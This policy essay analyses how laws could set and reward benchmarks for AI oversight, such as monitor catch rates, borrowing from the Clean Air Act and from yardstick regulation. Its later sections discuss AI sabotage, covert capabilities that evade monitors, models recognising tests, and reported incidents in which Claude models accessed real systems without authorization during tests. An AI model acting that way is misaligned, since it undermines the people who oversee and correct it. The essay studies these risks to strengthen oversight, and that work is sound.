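SB 53 creates a milder version of the ratchet effect. It makes the commitments in a large developer's published framework legally binding, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones that leave them more room. That can't fully explain why their frameworks are vague, because Pistillo found the same vagueness in policies that companies wrote before the law existed, though some may have expected such a law.

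Developers' support for common rules is just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI's models are easier to monitor than its competitors', the shared safety checks it has proposed would give it an advantage, much as Whirlpool hoped to gain from efficiency standards. But OpenAI could have made the same proposal simply because it thought monitoring was important. Sharing its monitoring methods with competitors would be better evidence of this motive, because it would reduce OpenAI's advantage.

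A regulator looking for concealment would probably learn more from internal documents than from published reports. It could compare a developer's score on the official test with the results its engineers recorded privately. In the European and British car cases, a participant came forward, and the authorities waived its fine in return. A developer that hides a good result on its own has no accomplice with a reason to confess, so the regulator would have to rely on inspections or on an employee willing to speak.

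## Rules that reward or protect the developer that leads

Lawmakers can reduce the burden that a good result places on the developer that achieves it, or they can make the result harder to hide. A rule against hiding a better oversight method may do nothing to encourage developers to create, deploy or measure one. The Clean Air Act has two provisions for plants that cut their emissions early. Neither has much of a track record, and both would need changes to suit an industry of five AI developers.

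### Leaving recent improvers out of the floor

For categories with at least 30 plants, the Act requires EPA to leave some of the cleanest plants out of the average that sets the floor, namely those that only recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate". The Act imposes this strict level, which takes little account of cost, on new plants in areas with polluted air. EPA excludes a plant if it first reached that level within 18 months before EPA proposed the standard or within 30 months before EPA issued the final version, whichever is later.

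Suppose an industry has 100 plants, so the best 12 percent are 12 plants. Three of them have just installed new controls and emit 1 unit each, while the other nine emit 3 each. The 12 plants average 2.5. If EPA leaves out the three recent improvers, the next three plants, which emit 4 each, take their places and the floor loosens to 3.25.

The three clean plants would comply easily with either number, so the exclusion mostly benefits their competitors. It also helps an innovator that owns dirtier plants, because improving one plant would otherwise tighten the rule for its other plants. For a company with a single plant, the exclusion may weaken the incentive to innovate, because in Puller's model part of the reward for innovating is that the stricter rule burdens rivals.

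A plant can also lose the exclusion while EPA is still writing the rule. Suppose a plant reaches the lowest achievable rate in March 2026 and EPA proposes a standard in January 2027. If EPA finishes the rule in January 2028, the 30-month window goes back to July 2025 and the plant is left out of the pool. If EPA takes a year longer, the window goes back only to July 2026 and, on the most natural reading of the Act, the plant is in the pool.

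Nobody seems to have counted how often EPA has applied the exclusion. Cole (2011) explains in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology* how the agency chose its pools for power plants. After removing some outliers, it ranked all the units for which it had emissions data and took the top 12 percent. Cole restates the 12 percent rule without mentioning the exclusion, but no unit may have qualified for it, so the omission is only weak evidence that EPA ignores the exclusion. The memo shows how much an exclusion could matter in a small pool. One subcategory had 36 units, but EPA had mercury data for only 11 of them, so two units set the mercury floor.

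With five AI developers, leaving out Developer A, the leader with a score of 90, would reduce the average to 60 and lower every developer's minimum by six points. A better rule would keep the leader in the average but delay counting its improvements. If a new monitor raised A's score from 90 to 95, the regulator could keep counting A at 90 for a year. A could then deploy the monitor and report its results without immediately raising the minimum, and would have to measure the monitor's performance to prove when the improvement began. But the delay would give A little reason to develop the monitor.

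The same rule should cover trials. EPA counted Kohler's kiln among the best performers after the company switched on a retired scrubber for a test, and an AI developer that expected the same treatment might avoid experimenting with expensive oversight. The Clean Air Act puts research laboratories in a separate category. Legislators would have to write any such protection into the law, because a regulator might not be able to add it later. EPA (2022) acknowledges that the D.C. Circuit struck down some boiler limits in 2016 because the agency had improperly excluded some units when setting those limits.

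### Six extra years for an early cut

The Act offered a more direct reward to plants that cut their emissions before EPA proposed a standard. A plant that cut its emissions by 90 percent, or 95 percent for particles, could get a permit with a limit based on that cut for six years after the normal compliance date. If it had gone from 100 units to 10 and the eventual standard required 4, it could stay at 10 for those six years. A plant could also qualify by committing to the cut before the proposal and making it by the end of 1993.

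A plant could have made the 90 percent cut easier by inflating its starting emissions, so the Act required a baseline of actual, verifiable emissions, normally from 1987 or later.

Few plants took up the offer. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Compliance Extensions for Early Reductions* (1994) lists 33 complete submissions by December 1993. EPA had approved three of them, from Dow Corning, Johnson & Johnson and Wyeth-Ayerst. There were fewer companies than submissions because a company could divide a site into several sources, and Allied-Signal alone had six.

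GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, found 40 active applications and 12 approvals by September 1994. EPA officials estimated that fewer than 10 percent of eligible plants were taking part. Makers of synthetic organic chemicals had submitted 53 applications but withdrawn 33, leaving 20 from an industry with about 370 plants subject to the first major standard.

Companies and officials told GAO that the baseline was a major obstacle. One plant had tracked its emissions by computer since before 1987 but still expected to need more than 900 staff hours to present the data in the form EPA required. Companies also worried that a state might impose stricter limits anyway, or that they would buy equipment and then find that the final rule required something different. EPA was also late in issuing its standards, so some plants got extra time without doing anything.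 GAO was describing the program's early years, and no later count seems to exist. The program's rules were still in the online federal code (eCFR) in August 2026.

(A smaller concession in the Act covers plants that installed certain advanced controls before EPA issued a standard. They do not have to meet the new standard for the same pollutants until five years after installation.)

An AI law could avoid the baseline problem by testing every developer when the law takes effect and measuring improvement from there. EPA considered a similar approach, requiring cuts from current emissions instead of historical ones. But six years would be far too long for AI. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling about every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would double 20 times in six years, and an oversight limit based on the old models would mean very little.

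Extra time also does not help a developer that already complies, such as Developer A, whose 90 percent is well above the floor of 66. The extension would mainly help a developer like E that cut its misses from 60 percent to 6 before the government proposed a rule allowing only 4. It would reward E for developing and deploying a much better method early, and for measuring it well enough to prove the cut, but it would not make A more willing to reveal its next improvement.

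### Targets set from competitors' results

Excluding A from the pool gives all five developers a floor of 60. In yardstick competition, which the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985, the regulator sets each firm's target from the other firms' results, so a firm's improvement can't raise its own target in the same round. Under that rule, only A would have a target of 60.

Shleifer was writing about local monopolies, such as utilities, whose prices a regulator controls. If the regulator sets each company's price from that company's own costs, a company that saves a dollar soon has to charge a dollar less. If the price instead depends on what similar companies spend, the company keeps the dollar. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) describes the underlying problem, which is that a regulator usually knows less than the company does about the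 company's technology and customers. A yardstick lets the regulator use information about the other companies instead.

For AI oversight, each developer's target would be the average score of the other four:

| Developer | Score | Target | Target if A improves to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 62.5 | 63.75 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 66.25 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 71.25 |
| E | 40 | 72.5 | 73.75 |

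When A improves by five points, its own target doesn't change, while each rival's rises by 1.25 points. Under a floor based on the average of all five, every target, including A's, would rise by one point. The yardstick therefore removes the immediate penalty for a good score and slightly increases the pressure on rivals.

The protection weakens over time. After A improves, D and E have to reach 71.25 and 73.75 to comply, instead of 70 and 72.5. Their higher scores then raise A's next target by about 0.6 points, but A still keeps most of its gain.

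If the yardstick were the legal minimum, it would be lowest for A, the developer with the best oversight, which could let its catch rate fall from 90 to 60 and still comply. E would face the highest minimum and have to improve by 32.5 points, instead of the 26 needed to reach the average of all five. A sensible law would therefore keep the common floor for everyone and use the yardstick only for rewards. If the government reduced a developer's regulatory fees by $1 million for every point above its target, a five-point improvement by A would save it $5 million with the yardstick and $4 million if the target were that average.

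Such a reward would encourage developers to create, deploy and report better methods. It would also encourage them to run tests if developers without a test result received nothing.

Collusion is the most serious threat. If all five developers agreed to score 50, every target would be 50 and everyone would pass. A developer that broke the agreement and scored 70 would raise the others' targets to 55. That gives each developer some reason to cheat, but publishing individual scores would help the others catch anyone who did. Carmakers have made and policed such agreements for years. The regulator could make collusion harder by paying an independent research group to run its own overseer on the same transcripts and adding that group's score to the average. If the group scored 80, each target would rise from 50 to 56 despite the agreement.

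The targets are also unreliable when they are based on few planted errors or few developers. If the regulator plants only 100 errors for each developer, chance alone could move E's target by about four points either way. In a subcategory containing only C and D, each developer's target would be the other's score.

The comparison is fair only if the firms face similar conditions. Shleifer suggested adjusting for measurable differences, so that a regulator would compare each company with the predicted performance of a company in its position. That works for hundreds of hospitals. With five AI developers, the regulator would have to predict each one's score from the other four. Adjusting for model ability and type of customer would mean estimating three numbers from those four scores, and the prediction would be little better than a guess. Giving all the overseers the same transcripts would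 reduce the differences without this adjustment.

### Reports, confidentiality and a duty to measure

These rules help only if the regulator learns the scores. Current AI laws require developers to report a good deal about risk but much less about how well their oversight works. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The statute doesn't require them to report the share of planted errors that their oversight catches.

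The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That would deter a developer from inventing a good score, but it would do much less to stop one from withholding a good score.

Confidential filing rules remove two reasons for a developer to withhold information, the fear that it will become public and the fear of being held to stated plans. California exempts the internal-risk summaries and incident reports from its public records law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice says that the AI Office will apply the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what it receives and will treat information about a company's future plans as subject to change. A developer can therefore describe an experimental monitor without committing itself to deploying it. However, confidentiality does not address a developer's fear that disclosure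 will lead to a stricter rule.

The Code's way of crediting better methods has the same problem. If a company achieves equal or better safety more efficiently by other means, the Code treats this as advancing the state of the art and "meriting consideration for wider adoption". That would please a company that wants recognition or hopes to burden its rivals, but a company worried about its own future obligations would see a warning that its optional method might become the standard.

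The law would have to require measurement explicitly, because a developer that never runs a test can't be penalized for misreporting the result. The regulator could require every developer to run a standard test twice a year. It could also give developers less credit when they test less. EPA's allowance for variation does the opposite, since a plant with few test runs usually gets a looser limit. The regulator could instead require an AI developer to show that its catch rate is above the floor even after subtracting a margin for chance. A developer that caught 80 of 100 planted errors could then claim about 72 percent, while one that caught 800 of 1,000 could claim about 77.5 percent.

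### Auditors and employees

An outside auditor can check whether a reported score is true and whether the test was fair. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. The EU Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. These evaluators mainly examine what the model can do, so they will not learn from their tests that the company has a better monitor it has never switched on.

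To find an undeployed method, an auditor would need to read internal research results and interview engineers. This would be intrusive, and it could backfire if engineers stopped writing up promising results. A regulator could limit the intrusion by asking only whether the company has tested any oversight method in the past year that did better than the one it uses. An executive would have to sign the answer, and the auditor would check a sample of the research records. This requirement would change reporting and reveal decisions not to deploy a better method, but it could not reveal research that the company had decided not to do.

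Employees may know that a developer has shelved a method even if no audit reveals it, but the law might not protect them if they disclosed it. SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect these employees when they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. An engineer who reveals that the company could catch 95 percent of errors but chooses to catch 90 percent may not be able to meet either condition.

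European employees may be in a stronger position. EU whistleblower law now covers breaches of the AI Act, and a signatory that tests its models with weaker methods than it has might be breaching its duty to use at least state-of-the-art testing. The experts who led drafting for the Code's safety chapter thought the existing protections were limited. They recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. The office opened a reporting tool in November 2025.

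A best-available benchmark could solve much of the problem by making it illegal to withhold a test result from the regulator. An employee who reported the missing result would then be reporting a breach of the law, and California already protects employees who do that if they work on those risks.

### Spreading a method without removing the reward

Publishing a method helps other developers oversee their models better, but the inventor loses its lead. In Puller's examples, firms without a fixed standard stopped innovating once 80 percent of their know-how leaked to a rival. A rule for sharing methods therefore has to leave the inventor some benefit from developing them.

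A leading developer that licenses its technology to competitors still earns income from it. If Developer B would have to spend $50 million to meet the legal minimum on its own, but only $10 million to adapt Developer A's monitor, A could charge just under $40 million for a license and B would still save money. If B had no other way to comply, A could charge almost any amount that didn't drive B out of the market. A would have that power because of the benchmark, much as Unocal did because of California's fuel standards.

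The Clean Air Act has a remedy for such cases. If a company needs a patented technology to comply, cannot reasonably obtain it, and has no reasonable alternative, the Attorney General can ask a court to order a license on reasonable terms. The court can order the license only if the patent's unavailability might substantially reduce competition or help create a monopoly. An AI law would need something broader, because a good monitor may consist mostly of unpublished know-how and a trained model, neither of which a patent license would provide. Developer A could instead run its monitor for B as a service, but B would then have to give a competitor the records of its agents' work.

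The Clean Air Act also lets the public learn how much a plant emits without learning exactly how the plant achieves that level. When EPA decides which emission controls are achievable, the measures it relies on must not compromise patents, trade secrets or confidential business information. Companies can also keep trade secrets in their filings confidential, but not emissions data. The equivalent for AI would be to publish every developer's catch rate and false-alarm rate but keep the design of its monitor secret, so competitors would know that a 95 percent catch rate was possible but not how to achieve it.

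Eder and colleagues would accept partial disclosure to protect security and keep a method effective. They do not list commercial advantage as a reason. Under their proposal, a developer could withhold the phrases that trigger its monitor, but it would probably have to describe the general design well enough for competitors to build something similar.

| Approach | What competitors get | What the inventor keeps |
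|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The whole method | Its reputation and a short head start |
| Licensing | The method, for a fee | Income and some control |
| Clean Air Act | The inventor's results | The method |
| Partial disclosure, as Eder and colleagues propose | Enough to adopt the method | Details that would help someone evade it |

The best starting point seems to be for developers to publish their results and keep their methods private, because the regulator needs only the results to compute a floor. The inventor of a better method would get a head start of perhaps a year, after which the regulator could order it to license the method if other developers had tried and failed to reach the floor. The inventor would then have a reason to develop and report a better method, and could earn money from its competitors' use of it. A year is a guess. Too short a period might prevent the inventor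 from ever recovering its costs, while too long a period could leave several generations of models with worse oversight than necessary.

### What competitors may share

Developers could also share methods voluntarily, and antitrust law allows more sharing than they may fear. American law flatly prohibits agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, but courts generally judge joint research and technical standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. A 1984 statute confirms this approach for joint research and limits the damages participants can owe if they have notified the government of their venture. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, and distinguished this from sharing information about prices and business plans.

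The Frontier Model Forum is an example of such sharing in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry group in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member discovers a way to disguise commands so that monitors miss them, it can tell the others, much as it would warn them about a computer virus. This improves everyone's oversight without requiring anyone to limit what they do.

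Common test formats and planted-error sets should usually be safe as well. The EU Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, as long as they comply with competition law. It also lets them use estimates produced with other providers when forecasting how soon their models will reach a higher level of risk. These forecasts are more sensitive because they could reveal when a competitor expects to release its next model. Aggregate figures, which the Code mentions, would reveal less than each company's own dates.

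The danger begins when developers discuss how much oversight they will do. An agreement to review no more than 5 percent of agents' actions, or to wait for each other before deploying a better monitor, would be hard to defend however much safety research the group also did. Even exchanging plans could have a similar effect, because a developer that learns none of its rivals will improve their monitors this year has less reason to improve its own.

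A 1969 settlement with the Justice Department put American carmakers under a much stricter rule, which barred them from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators. The ban on exchanging information kept each company's inventions private, which gave each more to gain from inventing but presumably slowed the spread of good ideas.

In 1981, the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew the restrictions. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981), Judge Curtis set the agreement aside because the department had skipped a legal procedure that required it to explain the change, discuss alternatives and invite public comment. The carmakers also had to disclose their relevant communications with federal officials.

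Congress could follow that example by giving AI developers a clearer antitrust exemption for safety work. The exemption could cover sharing vulnerabilities, test materials and completed research, but not release dates, oversight budgets or agreements about how strict oversight should be. Participating developers could send the regulator a record of what they exchanged, and smaller developers and university researchers could receive the same material unless it was too dangerous to circulate. With those limits, an exemption would make developers more willing to report their methods to each other. It would not give them a reason to develop new methods, and it could remove an existing reason if they had to share every improvement for free.

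## When the best existing practice is not safe enough

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. American courts still treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof.

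In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the tugboat case to AI. If courts judge negligence by reasonable practice rather than common practice, a developer could be liable for omitting a sensible precaution that its competitors also omit. Voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal standards institute NIST, may then carry legal weight.

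Hand's decision depended on a comparison of costs: a radio was cheap and a lost cargo was not. In a 1947 case he turned the comparison into a formula, under which it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss. Lawyers now usually apply the formula with P as the amount by which the precaution would lower that probability.

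The formula is hard to use on an immature method. Suppose a monitor costs $3 million a year and might prevent a loss of $1 billion. If it lowers the probability of the loss by half a percentage point, it is worth $5 million a year and leaving it out is negligent, but if it lowers the probability by a tenth of a point, it is worth $1 million and leaving it out is reasonable. A judge can't tell which is true if nobody has tested the monitor well enough.

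Writers on AI liability have a partial answer. Kierans and colleagues want courts to base their assessments on expert knowledge of the risks, and want developers to document their safety work, which would give a court a record to examine. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care that people took in building and using it. Either approach would expose a developer that had no monitor, but would help less with a developer that used the best monitor available when nobody knew how well it worked. A court could still ask why the developer had not tested the monitor, since a test with planted errors may take little effort even when the monitoring method is new.

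*The T.J. Hooper* may also turn out to be an easier case than AI oversight. Other tugs had working radios, so Hand was dealing with an industry that lagged behind its own best members, which is the problem a best-available benchmark is meant to solve. He did not have to decide what to do if no tug had a way of learning about the storm.

Liability also comes too late for the worst harms. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear accident could cost more than the industry could pay, and that the American cap on nuclear liability limits compensation without reducing the danger.

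### The Clean Air Act's second look at risk

Congress anticipated that the floor might not be strict enough. Within eight years of setting a technology-based standard, EPA has to consider the risk that remains when plants comply with it. The U.S. Code requires a further standard if one is needed to protect public health with an ample margin of safety, the same test that EPA had struggled to apply before 1990. The test is somewhat easier to apply at this stage because EPA already has data on what the plants emit, and people have had some protection in the meantime.

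For substances that may cause cancer, EPA must set a standard if the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime cancer risk of at least one in a million, but the standard doesn't have to reduce the risk to that level. EPA usually regards a risk of up to about 100 in a million as acceptable, then considers whether a further reduction is worth the cost. The D.C. Circuit accepted this approach in its 2008 decision on chemical facilities.

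In the earlier example of five plants, the floor was 4 units of mercury. If the pollutant were a carcinogen instead, and each unit added a risk of 50 in a million for the nearest neighbor, a plant at the floor would create a risk of 200 in a million. To reduce the risk to 100 in a million, it would have to emit no more than 2 units, as the cleanest plant already does. But if each unit added a risk of 200 in a million, the limit would have to be half a unit, which none of the five plants has ever achieved.

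A residual-risk standard also takes effect sooner than a floor. Existing plants have 90 days to comply, and EPA can extend this to two years only if the plant needs the time to install controls and people are protected from imminent danger in the meantime. Congress let plants that cut emissions early meet a looser technology standard for six years, but that concession doesn't apply to residual-risk standards.

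The reviews have a mixed record. Many were years late, and in 2017 a federal court had to set deadlines for about 20 industries. EPA also interprets the Act as requiring only one risk review for each standard, although it must review technology every eight years. Requiring only one risk review is a serious weakness when new evidence about a pollutant's risk emerges later. In 2016 EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas that some chemical plants emit, was a much more potent carcinogen than it had thought. The plants had already had their risk review, but EPA chose to conduct another and tightened their standards in 2024. Recomputing the floor could have missed the problem, because the plants' emissions had not changed.

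A floor is based on what companies can do, so it may be lower than the risk limit, which is based on what they must achieve to keep people safe. If no company can meet the risk limit, the regulator has to restrict the activity itself, as the law in the Kalkar reactor case allowed.

### What a risk limit would require of AI oversight

A regulator could convert a risk limit into a catch rate if it knew how often models attempted something seriously harmful:

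required catch rate = 1 − (tolerated misses ÷ expected attempts)

Suppose the law tolerates one undetected act of serious sabotage a year at each developer. The invented figures below use the 66 percent floor and Developer A's 90 percent score from the five-developer example.

| Attempts per year | Missed at the floor | Missed by Developer A | Catch rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 1 | 90% |
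| 100 | 34 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 340 | 100 | 99.9% |

Developer A meets the limit if its models make ten attempts a year and exceeds it by a factor of 100 if they make a thousand, although its monitor is equally good in both cases. A regulator who looked only at catch rates would not notice the difference. A weak monitor may also lead to little harm for a while if the models rarely attempt sabotage or cannot yet do much damage. The best current evidence suggests that this was the case at Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

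### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic was using only internally. One part of the report considers whether a model might use its access to sabotage an organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low.

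Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic had seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment had it existed.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably attempt sabotage many times, so the company would likely detect at least one attempt. A mediocre catch rate could therefore be good enough for reversible harms. If a monitor reads half of a model's activity and catches 66 percent of the attempts it reads, it has about a one in three chance of catching each attempt and a 2 percent chance of missing ten in a row. But this calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the model uses the same trick every time and the monitor can't recognize it, ten attempts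 are no easier to catch than one. Catching a later attempt also doesn't help if the first did irreversible damage, and Anthropic analyzes irreversible threats separately.

In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

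Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

If Anthropic's oversight is among the best in the industry, as the published comparisons suggest, this finding is a serious problem for a benchmark based only on practice. The regulator would require other companies to match safeguards that outside experts did not consider the main reason for safety. The main reason was limited capability, and every leading developer is trying to make its models more capable.

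### What Anthropic and other developers concede

Anthropic does not present its case as conclusive. Its report warns that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Its rating has also become less favorable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk from the company's earlier models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for tampering by AI models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

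In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three. That search left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company did not discover until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first search failed partly because it did not include the right transcripts, and a monitor's catch rate on planted errors would not reveal that kind of failure.

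Anthropic says some of the evidence it withholds could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers outside access as the alternative. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, on terms that did not apply to the review of the misalignment section. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but other outsiders then have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

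Other developers also acknowledge limits, as OpenAI has in describing its alignment measurements and safety cases. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework proposed automated monitoring of models' reasoning, but warned that this might not be enough once models could reason in ways people could not monitor. It described the additional safeguards that might then be needed as a matter for research.

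### Would a floor help, or only reassure people?

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic may be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He was writing about the company as a whole, but the same could be true of the best oversight method.

If the best existing practice is not safe enough, a legal floor could do harm by making people feel safe. A developer that passed could tell customers, investors and legislators that it met the highest standard in the industry, which would be true but misleading. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found critical safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance. A floor might also entrench weak methods. If the official test favored monitors that read a model's written reasoning, developers would have good reason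 to spend money improving those monitors, leaving less for methods that might work when a model's reasoning no longer revealed its plans.

A floor would still improve the weakest oversight now. In the five-developer example, raising D and E to 66 percent reduces the industry's missed errors by about a quarter if every developer's agents make the same number of errors. If A, B and C account for 80 percent of the errors in equal shares, and D and E account for the rest, the reduction is about 16 percent. These gains are worthwhile and don't require solving an open scientific problem. But they disappear if the leaders let their own scores fall to the required minimum.

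Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer raises standards for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. A legal floor would make part of that process compulsory, so the leader would no longer have to hope that competitors copied its safeguards. Critics answer that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to pause, so a leader can also lower its own standards.

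It may also be too early to write a standard. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require industry-wide technical standards. But she says the prerequisites are missing, including a shared understanding of what companies now do and how well it works. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence, partly because competitors learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents.

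Her argument is a good reason not to treat a catch rate as a measure of catastrophic risk. It is less persuasive as a reason to delay requiring tests, because the tests would produce some of the evidence she wants. The danger of false assurance is also greatest for the leaders, since a floor requires little of them. A second requirement for the leaders would therefore address the critics' main concern while keeping the floor's gains among weaker developers.

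### A floor and a risk threshold

The most direct way to copy the Clean Air Act would be to add a risk threshold to the floor. Nobody can yet measure the risk reliably, so an AI law would probably have to base the threshold on a capability instead. For example, once a model could do a specified kind of work without human help, its developer would need stronger safeguards than the floor required.

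Even this can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to private data for this review, so secrecy was not the only problem.

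Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it shouldn't be able to do so by itself when the threshold determines its legal obligations. The regulator should set that threshold and require stronger safeguards when a model has plausibly crossed it, without waiting for proof. Some developers would then pay for safeguards they did not yet need.

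### A floor and a duty to justify each release

The law could instead require a developer to justify each release with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer would have to explain why its evidence was good enough, and the regulator would not need to name every dangerous capability in advance. Outside review can improve such arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

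But a model's release is the wrong time to assess some risks. Anthropic, for example, used its Model 2 heavily inside the company while the public had no access to it. METR (2026) concluded in June that, for misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising than assessing one model at its release. It had just tried this approach in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the AI agents that these companies used internally.

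A sensible rule would therefore require a justification before employees start using a new model widely, and a regular review of the whole company afterwards. The reviewers would need more than the developer's own report, and the developer should not be able to veto their findings. If the developer had to keep some evidence from the public, the regulator should still see it.

### A bar where no adequate method exists

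Under the strictest combination, nobody could deploy a model in a particular way until someone had an adequate method of overseeing it. A law might apply this to agents that can, without a person's approval, change the code used to train or monitor their successors. Doubt about whether the method was adequate would count against deployment, even if every competitor had the same doubt.

It is hard to decide what counts as adequate. If the law required developers to rule out misalignment confidently, Anthropic's July models would have failed by METR's assessment, even though METR thought the risk they posed was low. Applying that requirement to every use of the models would have stopped much useful work to prevent a harm that probably would not have happened. Companies outside the law's reach could also have continued their work. The requirement is easier to defend for a few uses where a single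 failure could be irreversible.

The same models would have been treated very differently under each rule:

| Rule | What the regulator has to decide | Likely result for Anthropic's July 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Floor alone | Does the developer match the best performers? | Pass, if its oversight is as good as the comparisons suggest |
| Floor and risk threshold | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Disputed for automated research |
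| Floor and justification | Is the developer's argument good enough? | Low risk accepted, but more evidence required |
| Floor and bar on deployment | Is any oversight method adequate? | Restricted, unless limited capability counts as a reason for safety |

A model's limited capability should be a reason to allow its deployment, but only temporarily. A regulator could permit a developer to deploy a model because it was too weak to do serious damage, and record that as the reason. The permission would end when the developer had a more capable model, even if its monitor still scored 90 percent and every competitor scored less.
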